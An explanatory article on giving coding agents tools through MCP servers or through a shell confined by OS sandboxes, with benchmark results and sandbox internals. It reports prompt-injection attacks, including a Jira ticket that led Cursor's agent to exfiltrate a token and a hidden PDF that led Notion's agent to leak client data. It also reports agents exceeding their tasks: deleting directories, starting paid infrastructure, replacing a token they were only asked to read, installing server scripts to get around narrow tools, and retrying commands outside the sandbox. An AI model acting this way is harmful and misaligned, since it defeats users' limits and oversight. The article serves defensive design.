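# Sandboxes and general permissions as an alternative to per-tool servers for coding agents

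## What are the two ways of giving a coding agent access to tools?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files and running programs until it has finished a software task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A language model on its own only produces text, so these products need a way to turn that text into actions on a computer or a remote service.

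One way is to give the agent a catalogue of named tools, each of which does a particular job. Programs called tool servers publish the catalogue in a format defined by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The other way is to give the agent a shell, the command line that programmers use to run software such as git, npm and curl. An agent with a shell can run any program on the machine, so its limits have to come from the operating system, a container or a virtual machine. Claude Code and Codex support both ways, so the decision is how much to rely on each.

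### One turn of the loop

The model acts on the machine only through other software. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from August 2026, divides each step among three layers of software. The model chooses an action, such as running the project's tests, and writes a request for it. The harness, which is the program around the model, checks the request against the user's policy and passes it on. The operating system or a remote service then carries it out. In the slides' example, the command `pytest -q` outputs a line reporting two failed tests and fourteen passed. The harness adds that line to the model's context (the text the model uses to produce its next output), and the model chooses its next action. Anthropic describes the same cycle for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* also uses the word "harness" for the part of Codex that runs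 the cycle.

Nothing changes on disk until the harness acts, so the harness is an obvious place to put a check. But one request can trigger many actions. In an example from UT Austin's slides, a typed request to fix a crash on empty searches starts six processes, including a text search, a type checker and two test runs. People who have to approve every one soon start clicking "allow" without looking, which Scott Logic, a software consultancy, calls permission fatigue.

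### Opening a pull request both ways

A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch of a project's code into another, usually posted on a site such as GitHub so that colleagues can review it. Agents open pull requests frequently, and the task is small enough to follow from start to finish.

With MCP, the exchange starts before the model has chosen anything. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the specification, defines a message named `tools/list`, to which a server replies with a schema for each tool. A tool schema gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the parameters it takes, with their types and a note of which ones the caller must supply. The harness shows these schemas to the model. When the model picks a tool, the harness sends the server a second message, `tools/call`. GitHub (2026) publishes its own tool server, and version 1.4.0,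 from June 2026, includes a tool for this job with five required arguments. Leaving out some housekeeping fields, a call looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_pull_request",
    "arguments": {
      "owner": "acme",
      "repo": "widget",
      "title": "Handle empty queries",
      "head": "fix-empty-query",
      "base": "main"
    }
  }
}
```

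In a shell, the agent runs `gh`, GitHub's command-line program:

```
gh pr create --title "Handle empty queries" --body "Fixes the crash" --head fix-empty-query
```

The shell version leaves more details to defaults. According to GitHub's *gh pr create* manual page, the program takes the target branch from the local git configuration, or uses the repository's default if none is set there. Without `--head`, it uses the current branch as the source, and if that branch is not yet on GitHub, it offers to upload it or create a fork. The `--dry-run` option prints the details without creating a pull request, but may still push changes. On success, the command prints the new pull request's address, and the harness returns that text to the model.

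The two versions differ in where the model gets information about the operation. An MCP server sends it with the tool's schema, so a model can use a tool that did not exist when the model was trained. With `gh`, the model relies on its training and the program's help text. In *39 posts tagged “model-context-protocol”*, a running collection on his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) argues that leading models can already use `gh` well with almost no extra text, whereas tool schemas take up context before any work begins. Other research examines how much this affects performance.

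The two approaches also differ in whether the agent can read the credential. GitHub hosts a version of its tool server that the user signs in to through the browser or with an access token. A user who runs the server locally passes it the token as an environment variable. Either way, the model can ask the server to open a pull request without seeing the token. According to GitHub's *gh auth login* page, `gh` keeps its token in the system's credential store, or in a plain text file if it finds no such store, and also accepts a token from the environment. The command described in GitHub's *gh-auth-token* (2026) manual page prints the token, so an agent that can run `gh` freely can usually obtain the token as well as use it.

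MCP can keep credentials separate from the model, but giving the same agent an unrestricted shell can remove that separation. GitHub notes that some applications require users to write the token directly into a configuration file, which an agent with such a shell can read.

The two approaches differ most in where someone can impose a limit. An MCP call names its operation, so several parties can refuse it. The harness can block `create_pull_request` by name. Whoever starts GitHub's server can offer only selected tools, or turn on a read-only mode that removes every tool that writes, even one the user has explicitly requested. Since the specification of 28 July 2026, calls over the web also carry the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can authorise or reject a call without parsing the rest of it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

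GitHub itself checks the token's scopes, the broad categories of permission attached to it, but these are coarse. In GitHub's list, opening a pull request, merging one and deleting a file all require the same `repo` scope. A token that lets an agent propose a change this way also lets it merge the change, and it is the choice of tools that keeps the two apart. (GitHub also issues fine-grained tokens, which it ties to particular resources.)

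For the shell command, GitHub applies the same check on the token, and the operating system can restrict which files and hosts `gh` reaches. With a `repo` token, neither control distinguishes opening a pull request from merging one. The harness can try to tell them apart by inspecting the command text, but this is a weak safeguard.

### Why a shell needs a different kind of limit

The harness checks a requested action against permission rules before the action starts. In Claude Code, a rule can allow an action, deny it, or require the user's approval. Claude Code applies deny rules first and allow rules last, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrower allow rule. Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces these rules. Prompt instructions affect what the model attempts, but they don't change what the harness permits.

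A permission rule works fairly well for a named tool, because the name refers to one operation that the server's developer wrote. It is less reliable for shell commands, because it can only match the command's text, and the same program can be run using many different strings. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, a deny rule on shell commands "isn't a security boundary around the program", since it catches the usual form of a command and misses others.

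Better matching would not solve the larger problem that the rule controls only whether a program may start. If a user has approved `npm test`, the command runs whatever test script the project defines, which the agent may have edited a minute earlier. The script loads libraries, which can start further programs. Scott Logic notes that checks before execution can only allow or block a program and do not constrain it afterwards. An agent can do little useful work unless it may run code it has written, but that permission in effect lets it run anything.

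All of those programs also have ambient authority, meaning the access a program gets from the user account it runs under. On a typical developer's machine, according to the software company VirtusLab, this covers SSH keys, cloud tokens, browser profiles, and credential helpers that silently grant access to other services. The process started by `npm test` can reach all of these, even though none of them appear in the command.

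The gap also affects rules that appear to protect files. The University of Vermont's guidance for its users notes that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in reading and editing tools or through the shell, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* gives the example of a rule that stops the built-in tool from reading a user's SSH keys but lets the shell's `cat` command print them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code applies such rules to `cat` and other file commands it recognises, so that example no longer holds, but the rule still doesn't stop a Python script that opens the file itself.

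A sandbox is a boundary on the files, network and other resources that a program can reach, enforced from outside the program. It applies for as long as the program runs and covers every process the program starts, however the original command was written. A sandbox determines what an agent can reach, while a permission rule determines when it needs approval ("What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" in UT Austin's slides). Codex sets the boundary with `sandbox_mode` and the prompts with `approval_policy`. A suitable sandbox reduces the need for prompts, because a user can let an agent run hundreds of commands unattended if none of them can reach anything valuable.

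A coding agent may run without a sandbox, or with one that covers only some of its tools. According to the same slides, a fresh installation of Codex lets the agent write only in the workspace (the project directory) and leaves network access off. Claude Code's sandbox was off by default in October 2026. Anthropic explains that even when it is on, it covers only shell commands, while the built-in file tools, hooks (user-defined scripts) and local MCP servers run outside it. A local MCP server is another program with ambient authority. It offers the model a narrow interface, but the protocol does not limit what the server itself can do.

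### The threats

A coding agent with the developer's full permissions can do damage through an ordinary misunderstanding, without any attacker. VirtusLab cites developers whose agents deleted the wrong directory, in some cases a whole home folder, and others whose agents found cloud credentials and started paid infrastructure that nobody had asked for. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

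Prompt injection is text that steers an agent into following an attacker's instructions when the agent reads it. It is possible because a model receives the user's request and the contents of files, tickets and web pages as one body of text, and can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. Willison describes an August 2025 demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs against Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Many companies turn support emails into tickets in Jira, a system for tracking work, so a stranger can create a ticket by sending an email. Zenity put disguised instructions in one of these tickets. When a developer asked the agent to look at the ticket through a Jira tool server, the agent would, at least some of the time, search the repository for an access token and send it to a web address the attacker controlled.

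A malicious dependency is a software package that contains hostile code. The attacker doesn't have to fool the model, because package managers commonly run scripts during installation, and builds and tests later run the package's code, all with the permissions of the user's account. The install command itself looks normal, so checking it against a permission rule reveals nothing suspicious. The package's documentation can also carry injected text to an agent that reads it.

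The remaining threat is a model that works around a restriction. When a limit makes a command fail and the task is still unfinished, the model tries another route. No attacker is involved, and the model may be treating the limit as one more technical obstacle. Anthropic's Claude Code has a supervised version of this, in which the model may ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual approval mode, the user normally sees a prompt. However, an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt, so a rule written to reduce clicking can let a command out of the sandbox. Users can turn the retry off.

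Stealing data through prompt injection requires three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that can carry an attacker's instructions, and a means of sending data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, and Willison knows of no other reliable defence. A coding agent tends to have all three from the start, since it works on private source code, reads issues and packages written by strangers, and uses the network to install software.

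A named tool can complete the trifecta just as `curl` can, by giving the agent a way to send data out, and a harmless-sounding name may make the danger harder to spot. In September 2025 the researcher Abi Raghuram reported an attack on the agent in Notion, a note-taking product. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent, which had no shell, to put confidential client data into a web address and pass that address to its search tool.

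An attacker needs less from an agent to cause damage than to steal data. The agent only has to read hostile text and be able to do something like delete a database. It doesn't need access to secrets or a way to send them out. Tim Kellogg, whose scheme Willison recommends, therefore labels tools red if they expose the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if they perform critical actions, and tries to avoid having both in the same session. A full shell is both red and blue unless something outside it blocks either the untrusted instructions or the critical actions.

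### Can one boundary replace many interfaces?

A list of tools is not enough to contain a coding agent. The agent has to build and test code, so it runs arbitrary programs with whatever permissions its environment gives them, however careful the tool schemas are. That is the best argument for a general boundary such as a sandbox, and it holds whether or not the agent also uses MCP.

A tool catalogue may still be needed inside a sandbox, because the sandbox controls access to files and network destinations. Reading an issue, opening a pull request and merging one are all requests to GitHub, typically with the same credential, so a sandbox that allows one may well allow the others. Scott Logic adds that agents need access to source control, issue trackers and documentation to be of much use, and that with this access they may hold most of the developer's privileges. Capabilities, unforgeable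 references that each grant a specific right to a specific resource, are one proposal for setting finer limits without writing a separate tool for every operation.

Willison wrote in September 2026 that there is "almost no reason" to use MCP with a full terminal agent that has unrestricted internet access. He added that anyone who wants something less reckless will soon want control over which services the agent can reach, logins that don't expose keys to the agent, a sensible way for users to connect new services, and a strong audit log. He said MCP makes all of these much easier to provide. A sandbox with general permissions would have to provide them by other means. The open questions are whether it can and whether the result would be any simpler than the tool servers it replaces.

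## Does an agent work better with a shell than with a catalogue of tools?

In 2025 several programmers who use coding agents every day argued that most tool servers were unnecessary, because an agent with a shell could do the same work for less. Tests since then partly support them. Agents with a shell have completed far more tasks than agents with ready-made MCP tools, but mostly because the tools lacked operations the tasks needed. When researchers gave both kinds of agent the same operations, neither did consistently better.

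### The case for the shell

The simplest argument for a shell is that models already know programs such as `gh` from their training. For a program the model has never seen, Willison (2025) tells the agent to run it with `--help`, and finds that this works particularly well if the help text includes examples.

An agent can also combine shell commands. Zechner (2025), in *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, objects that any result from an MCP server must pass through the model's context before the agent can save it or use it with something else. A shell command can send its output straight to a file or another program. Schmid (2026), in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, gives the example of server logs that are too large for a model to read. The agent writes a script that loads the compressed logs into a temporary database, matches failed requests with their errors, and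 prints a short record for each of the five web addresses that failed most often, so only those five records enter the context.

Schmid also stripped a harness of its separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files, leaving little more than the shell. The agent did as well or better on the same coding tasks, though Schmid gives no figures. The test covered only built-in tools, so it is only indirect evidence about tool servers.

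An agent with a shell can also use programs that have no tool server. According to Pedal Assist Coding's *MCP vs. Bash* (2026), the build tool Gradle has a rich command line but no MCP server of its own, so a user who wants a server has to trust a third party's. The agent can also write a missing command itself. When Zechner's browser scripts could not read certain cookies, instructing Claude to create a script that could took less than a minute.

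### What tool schemas cost

The argument programmers repeated most often in 2025 was that tool schemas take up context. Models process text as tokens, each a short word or part of one, and can take in only a limited number at once. Providers also charge by the token.

Zechner measured two popular servers that let an agent operate a web browser. One had 21 tools and took 13,700 tokens, and the other had 26 tools and took 18,000, or about 650 to 690 tokens per tool. At roughly 700 tokens each, 80 tools would take 56,000 tokens, more than a quarter of the 200,000 that Claude could hold at the time. Willison relays an estimate of 55,000 tokens for the GitHub server of August 2025, which then had 93 tools, and Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documentation gives about the same total for a typical set of five servers. Zechner replaced the browser servers with a handful of scripts whose description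 took 225 tokens.

The harness has to send the schemas with every request, because the model keeps nothing between requests. Over twenty requests, 56,000 tokens of schemas add up to 1.12 million input tokens. Providers discount repeated text heavily. If they take 90 per cent off after the first request, the schemas are billed as the equivalent of about 160,000 full-price tokens, but they still occupy the same share of the context. In CNCF's *Tool descriptions are eating up all your AI tokens* (2025), an everyday request to list the ten latest issues in a GitHub repository used 102,000 tokens with 114 tools installed.

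A long catalogue can also make the model worse at choosing the right tool. According to Anthropic, Claude's accuracy at this declines significantly when it has more than 30 to 50 tools.

Harness developers have since learned to avoid most of this overhead by loading schemas only on demand. The harness gives the model a search tool in place of the full catalogue. To post a message, for example, the model searches for a suitable tool, and the harness adds the schemas of the best matches to the context. In the example in Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the search tool takes about 500 tokens, and the three to five tools that a task typically needs add about 3,000. The total context at the start of work, including everything else the model reads, drops from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

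Accuracy also rose in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic was testing its own feature, but the tools and the protocol stayed the same, so the results suggest that much of the harm came from how the harness presented the catalogue.

Each search uses roughly 200 tokens, while deferring the tools saves over 10,000, according to finisky's *Deferred Tool Loading in Claude Code*. A search also adds a round trip to the model, and Anthropic's *Tool search* guide says that loading everything at the start is usually faster with fewer than about ten tools. Tool search is on by default in Anthropic's agent software. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, uses it only with a supported model and enough tools to cross a threshold, according to GitHub's *Tool search* page. A harness can also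 let the agent write code that calls MCP tools, which removes Zechner's objection about combining results.

The 55,000-token figure applies to a harness that loads every tool definition. It was a good reason to avoid large tool servers in August 2025, but it is a much weaker one for a harness that searches for the tools it needs.

### A test on 729 business tasks

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on three pieces of business software. The researchers work mainly at ServiceNow, whose IT support system supplied 330 of the tasks. Another 192 came from GitLab, which hosts code, and 207 from ERPNext, an open-source program for records such as orders and invoices. The tasks were short, such as filing an incident report, filtering a list or ordering a tablet from the company catalogue. After each attempt, a program checked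 the platform or the agent's answer against the expected result.

One agent had the tools of a widely used open-source MCP server for the platform. Another had a terminal and a file system, and could write its own calls to the platform's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. A third used a web browser. Each agent ran with four of the best models available in early 2026.

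The terminal agent succeeded on 73 to 79 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, and the MCP agent on 33 to 39 per cent. The browser agent did about as well as the terminal agent with three of the models, but usually cost several times as much. Two further experiments, also in the table, help explain the gap between the terminal and the MCP tools.

| Model | MCP tools, all 729 tasks | Terminal, all 729 tasks | MCP tools, 444 tasks feasible for all | Terminal, same 444 tasks | One generic API tool, all 729 tasks |
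|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 72.7% | 51.6% | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 78.7% | 60.0% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 38.8% | 73.5% | 59.9% | 75.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 77.5% | 56.8% | 78.3% | not tested |

Many of the failures were inevitable because the necessary tools were missing. The ServiceNow server had no tool for ordering from the catalogue, for example, and gaps like this made 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks impossible. When the researchers counted only the 444 tasks that every agent could in principle do, the terminal's lead fell from 35–40 percentage points to 15–22.

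Most of what remained came from tools that were too narrow. A tool for creating an incident might let the agent fill in only a handful of the dozens of fields the API accepts, so the agent cannot complete a task that needs one of the others. Adding more tools of this kind does not necessarily help. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, and agents using it completed 12 to 19 per cent of the tasks. The ERPNext server had only seven, but those tools could create, read or update any type of record, and agents using them came within 7 to 12 points of agents using the terminal.

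In one experiment, Bechard and colleagues replaced the agent's shell and file system with a single tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which sends any request to the platform's API and returns the response. The platform's address and login were built in. This agent did slightly better than the terminal agent with both models they tried. It also cost less per task, at $0.15 against $0.56 with Sonnet and $0.25 against $1.22 with Opus.

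That is strong evidence that the terminal agent succeeded because it could send any request the API would accept, not because it had a shell. The agent's behaviour fits this explanation. In the ServiceNow runs examined in detail, 97.3 per cent of its actions were `curl` commands, which it used to send web requests.

The experiment applies to the part of a coding agent's work that involves outside services, such as reading issues or opening pull requests, where one flexible tool may do as well as a shell. It does not show that the agent could do without a shell altogether. Bechard and colleagues point out that their single tool cannot save a large result to a file and filter it, update dozens of records in one loop, or handle file uploads. They add that their tasks seldom required such operations, which are constantly needed when building and testing software.

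The 33 to 39 per cent measures the particular MCP servers tested, not MCP in general. The researchers used the servers as they found them, and a more complete server would have done better. The terminal agent did worse than the browser agent on ten tasks that required an administrator to act as another user. It failed every time with every model, because the platform keeps the state for this in browser cookies, while the browser agent needed two clicks and succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

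The study also gives some support to the argument from familiarity. Giving the terminal agent the platforms' official documentation made almost no difference overall, apparently because the models already knew enough or could work out the rest by trying requests. But the documentation raised Sonnet's success rate by 4.7 points on ERPNext, which is less common. In another experiment, where the agent could keep notes between tasks, Sonnet wrote 25 files on ERPNext and only two on GitLab, whose API it evidently knew well. On ServiceNow, the notes cut the average cost of a task by 44 per cent. A company whose internal systems are not in any model's training data should therefore expect to write some documentation for its agents, whichever interface it picks.

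### When both interfaces offer the same operations

In *MCP vs CLI*, Zechner (2025) had already run a small test that kept the available operations the same. Zechner wrote terminalcp, a program that lets an agent operate interactive software such as a debugger, and made it available both as an MCP server and as an ordinary command. Claude Code used each version ten times on each of three tasks. For comparison, it did the same with tmux and screen, two long-established programs for managing terminal sessions, for a total of 120 runs.

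Both versions of terminalcp succeeded every time. The MCP runs took 51 minutes and cost $19.45 in total, while the command-line runs took 66 minutes and cost $19.95. Zechner called the comparison "a wash". The command-line runs took longer partly because Claude Code had a smaller model check every shell command for malicious content, which it did not do for MCP calls.

The benchmark also weakens the argument from familiarity somewhat. Claude knew tmux and screen from its training but had never seen terminalcp. With a page of instructions, terminalcp still cost less overall than tmux, although tmux was cheaper on the two simpler tasks. Screen failed one of the three tasks every time. A clear description can evidently make up for a lack of training data. The MCP version was also economical, because Zechner had put all its functions into one tool instead of writing a tool for each. The test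 covered only three tasks and one model, and Zechner did not intend it as fully scientific.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026) ran a similar experiment with much tighter controls in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*. They took three simulated environments in which an agent does household chores, shops online or carries out science experiments, and defined each possible action once. Their software presented these actions to the model either as MCP tools with schemas or as commands with flags, and the same program carried out the chosen action in both cases. The "command line" in this study is a fixed list of commands. The agent could not write scripts, pass output from one command to another or run anything else, so the experiment tests the form of the interface but not the freedom a real shell provides.

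Across six models and three environments, commands scored higher in ten of the eighteen comparisons and MCP tools in eight, typically by about four points. A few differences were much larger. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, scored 56.7 per cent on the household tasks with commands and only 20.1 per cent with MCP tools. On the shopping tasks it did better with MCP, by 64.4 to 59.5. It used 54,900 more tokens per household task with MCP than with commands, but 35,000 fewer per shopping task.

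Some of these losses occurred because the model chose a sensible action but wrote it in a form that the interface rejected. Shi and colleagues tested a fix that asks the model to rewrite the action without changing its choice. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised scores under both interfaces in all three environments, by up to nine points.

None of the three environments involves software development, and several of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact scores are weak evidence about Claude Code or Codex. The difference between the two comparisons is more useful. The terminal led by 35 to 40 points when the MCP tools covered only part of the work, but when both offered the same operations, the typical gap was about four points and could favour either side. Before choosing between a particular tool server and a shell, it therefore makes sense to check first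 whether the server can do everything the job requires.

### The harness can matter more than the interface

Published estimates of MCP's token use range from about 3 to 35 times that of the command line. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on one job in a private GitHub repository. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and report how many files a directory contained. The researchers ran the job with seven harnesses and five models, though not in every combination, and queried GitHub after each run to check what the agent had done. Five of the harnesses did the job both with and without GitHub's MCP server, which offered 44 tools. The other two, pi and Tau, don't support MCP.

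In thirteen cases, the same harness and model finished the job with both MCP and the shell. MCP used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the shell, with a median of 0.93. Nine of the thirteen ratios were between 0.61 and 1.30. Among repeated identical runs, the largest typically used about one and a half times as many tokens as the smallest, so most of the thirteen differences could easily be due to chance.

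The ratio of 29 comes from a single pair of runs, in which Codex ran a 27-billion-parameter model. It used 83,247 tokens with the shell. With MCP it used 2,418,828, because the model repeated itself across 108 tool calls before finishing. Anyone who tested only that combination would have reported an enormous penalty for MCP. Alier Forment and colleagues suspect that this is why earlier estimates differed so much, and they consider their own comparison of the two interfaces inconclusive.

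The choice of harness had a larger and steadier effect. With no MCP server attached, a typical successful run used 14,660 tokens under pi, 82,378 under Codex and 410,797 under Claude Code, although the last figure rests on two runs. Part of the reason is that a large harness sends more with every request. Claude Code's shell-only runs started at around 22,000 tokens because they included the schemas of its 27 built-in tools, which it resent at every step. pi and Tau send far less, but they also differ from the other harnesses in ways the researchers did not measure, so their results can't be attributed entirely to the lack of MCP support.

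The same data allow a rough check on loading schemas on demand. According to Nous Research's *Tool search* documentation, one of the harnesses, Hermes, gives the model tools for searching the catalogue, reading a schema and calling the tool it describes. Hermes sent seven schemas per request in these tests, while the other four harnesses sent all 44 of GitHub's on top of their own. Claude Code was among the four, so Anthropic's default evidently does not take effect in every setup. Successful MCP runs took a median of 70,836 tokens under Hermes and 216,986 under the others. But Hermes used 83,954 tokens with no MCP server at all, so it seems to use fewer tokens than the others for other reasons as well.

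The shell and MCP failed equally often, in 3 of 19 runs each, and in 4 of 29 each when the researchers repeated the runs on their own hardware. In the first set, failed runs accounted for 12.9 per cent of the money spent on MCP and 2.2 per cent of the money spent on the shell, but there were only six failures in total, so one or two runs could change this comparison.

A preliminary experiment found that agents often ignore the interface they are supposed to use. In 21 runs with GitHub's MCP server attached and working, six used only the MCP tools, and another six finished the job through the shell without calling any MCP tools. Some agents bypassed both and called GitHub's API directly. Telling the agent in the prompt which interface to use made no material difference. Removing the shell's GitHub credentials worked better, although some agents with MCP still mixed in shell commands. A benchmark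 that doesn't check which interface the agent used may therefore attribute the shell's cost to MCP, and a log of only MCP calls would omit whatever the agent did by other means.

The study covers one job on a service with an excellent command-line program. The success of pi and Tau shows that MCP was unnecessary for that job. A tool server would presumably compare better where no good command-line program exists.

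### Do smaller models need a catalogue?

By July 2026 Willison had become more favourable to MCP. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, Willison (2026) argues that using a shell effectively takes a strong model, whereas models small enough to run on a laptop can handle MCP tools reasonably well.

Bechard and colleagues tested two such models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the terminal agent's success rate fell by 23 and 31 points, and the MCP agent's by only 5 and 14. As Willison expects, a catalogue does seem to make things easier for a weaker model, because the model doesn't have to work out how to phrase each request. But the terminal agent still did better, completing 46 and 55 per cent of the tasks compared with the MCP agent's 23 and 32 per cent, because the catalogue still lacked the same tools.

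The 27-billion-parameter model in the GitHub study also did better with a shell than its size might suggest, completing 19 of 20 attempts without MCP under five of the seven harnesses. Under the other two, Claude Code and opencode, it sometimes failed with the shell alone but completed every attempt with the MCP server attached. Whether a small model benefits from MCP may therefore depend on its harness.

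A well-made command-line program can give an agent much of the help that a good MCP tool does, and the agent can still combine it with other commands. A programmer quoted by Willison (2026) reports that cheap models succeed reliably when the program handles details like paging through results and recognising a failed login, but that only expensive models succeed with the bare API.

### The price of flexible access

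The terminal agent in the ServiceNow study succeeded mostly because it could send any request that its login permitted, but this also meant that nothing in the interface kept it to the task. Bechard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 6,000 runs for requests that would alter data. The terminal agent sent an average of 3.3 per task, compared with 1.2 for the MCP agent. Much of the difference came from trial and error. The platforms refused 31 per cent of the terminal agent's attempts, compared with 2 per cent of the MCP agent's.

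The agents rarely tried to make unrequested changes. On tasks that only required looking something up, the terminal agent tried to change something in 9 of 465 runs and the MCP agent in 2 of 466. One of these tasks was to read the access token for a news feed. With three of the four models, an agent tried to replace the token instead, which on a real system could cut off everyone using the old one. The audit covers the agents' requests and not the final state of the platforms, so it may have missed side effects. The tasks were also simple, and the researchers expect unintended changes to matter more in harder work.

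The narrow catalogue restricted the MCP agent less than it appeared to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent had no tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to install a script on the server and ran code there with the full permissions of its login. Bechard and colleagues note that this workaround is harder to audit than the plain request it replaced.

None of these studies tested security, for example by planting hostile instructions for the agents to read or trying to make them leak a secret. Bechard and colleagues state that they ran no adversarial tasks, and the other experiments recorded scores, tokens, time and money. The results support giving an agent broad access to the systems it works with, but an attacker who gains influence over the agent gets the same access. This is also true of the generic API tool, which did as well as the terminal because it accepted every request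 the login allowed. The limits on either one have to come from outside the interface.

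## How does an operating system confine an agent's commands?

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally grants whatever the user's account allows. A sandbox gives the kernel a second, stricter set of limits for one command and everything it starts.

According to *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026), Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026. Such a sandbox confines commands on the user's machine, where the project and installed tools already are, whereas a container or virtual machine provides a separate environment.

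### How child processes inherit the limits

On macOS and Linux, the harness starts a small helper program, which sets up the limits and then runs the requested command under them. The kernel passes the limits to every process that the command creates. If an agent runs `npm test`, the limits apply to npm, to the test runner that npm starts, and to any program that the tests launch. A process can usually add restrictions to itself, but it can't remove the ones it inherited. OpenAI's *Sandbox* page lists git, package managers and test runners among the programs that inherit Codex's limits.

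Some programs, such as `sudo`, normally run with more rights than the user who starts them. Linux's "no new privileges" setting prevents this for a process and its descendants. Codex turns this setting on, according to OpenAI's notes on its Linux sandbox.

Only a command's descendants inherit its limits. Other programs are already running on the machine, and some do work on request. Docker's background service, for example, can start containers with access to the whole disk. A sandboxed command that could send requests to that service could use it to get around its own file limits. A sandbox therefore has to restrict communication with other local programs as well as access to files and the internet.

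The harness also has to apply the limits again each time it starts a new command. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in Codex version 0.170.0 (18 November 2026) for permission updates and child threads that lost existing sandbox restrictions. The kernel can't correct such a mistake because it enforces only the limits the harness gives it.

### macOS: a profile attached to the process

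Seatbelt is macOS's built-in sandboxing framework. A profile lists what a process may do, and the kernel checks the process's requests against it. Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Zed, which has its own agent, all use Seatbelt. Codex runs each command through Apple's `sandbox-exec` program with a profile that matches the user's chosen sandbox mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

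A much simplified profile might look like this:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/widget"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/ana/widget/.git"))
(deny network*)
```

Later rules override earlier ones. This profile forbids writing anywhere, then permits it inside the project, and then forbids it again in the directory where git keeps the project's history. The last line blocks the network. The profile has no rule about reading, so the command can read anything the user can.

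On a Mac, a real profile also has to cover background system services. According to Zed's *Sandboxing* documentation, commands can reach only a list of services that development tools need. The list leaves out services that could launch a program outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or record audio. Claude Code similarly blocks Apple Events, the messages that one Mac application uses to control another.

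The harness can generate a new profile for each command, so changing the limits takes little work. According to OpenAI's *Permissions* page, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the policy the user has selected.

### Linux: a private view of the filesystem

Linux has no single equivalent of Seatbelt, so harnesses combine several kernel features. The most important is the namespace, which gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares. A separate mount namespace can give processes their own arrangement of files and directories, and a separate network namespace gives them their own network connections.

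Bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, is a small program that creates namespaces and starts a command inside them. It fills the new view of the filesystem using bind mounts, which make an existing directory appear at a chosen place, either writable or read-only. Leaving out some housekeeping options, a harness could run a project's tests like this:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
  --bind /home/ana/widget /home/ana/widget \
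  --ro-bind /home/ana/widget/.git /home/ana/widget/.git \
  --unshare-net \
  npm test
```

Bubblewrap applies the options in order. The first makes the whole disk appear read-only, the second makes the project directory writable, and the third makes the git directory read-only again. The command sees the real files, so its changes to the project are permanent. `--unshare-net` puts the command in a new network namespace with no outside connection. If a test then tries to change `/home/ana/.bashrc`, it gets a read-only file system error, although the same user could edit that file in an ordinary terminal.

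The same method can also hide files. When a user restricts what Codex may read, OpenAI's Linux sandbox starts with an empty filesystem and adds read-only views of selected directories, including system ones such as `/usr` and `/etc`. The confined command can't see anything else on the disk.

Bubblewrap sets up this view before the command starts, so it can't easily protect a file that doesn't exist yet. Claude Code gets around this by creating an empty read-only file at the protected path while a command runs and deleting it afterwards. Zed warns that an agent with write access to a directory that isn't yet a git repository could create a `.git` directory there, which the sandbox would not protect.

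Bubblewrap also depends on ordinary users being able to create namespaces. Attackers have exploited that feature, so recent versions of Ubuntu restrict it, and some of those versions need an extra profile to exempt bubblewrap.

#### seccomp

seccomp lets a process install a filter that the kernel runs on each of its system calls. The filter can accept or refuse a call based on its type and its simple numerical arguments. It can't see which file a program wants to open, because that argument is only a pointer to text in the program's memory. seccomp is therefore unsuitable for a rule such as "write only in this directory", but works well for switching off a whole type of operation.

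Claude Code uses seccomp to block Unix domain sockets, which programs use to communicate with other programs on the same machine, including Docker's service. Its bubblewrap sandbox works without this filter, which Anthropic lists as an optional component that some users have to install separately. Codex uses seccomp to limit network access. According to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex puts a command in a disconnected namespace when the network is off, and uses a filter to block direct connections when traffic has to go through a proxy.

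#### Landlock

Landlock restricts a process by path without building a new view of the filesystem. The process gives the kernel a list of directories and the rights to keep in each, and the kernel then refuses access beyond that list. Landlock needs no namespaces, and Vaughan calls it lighter than bubblewrap but less comprehensive.

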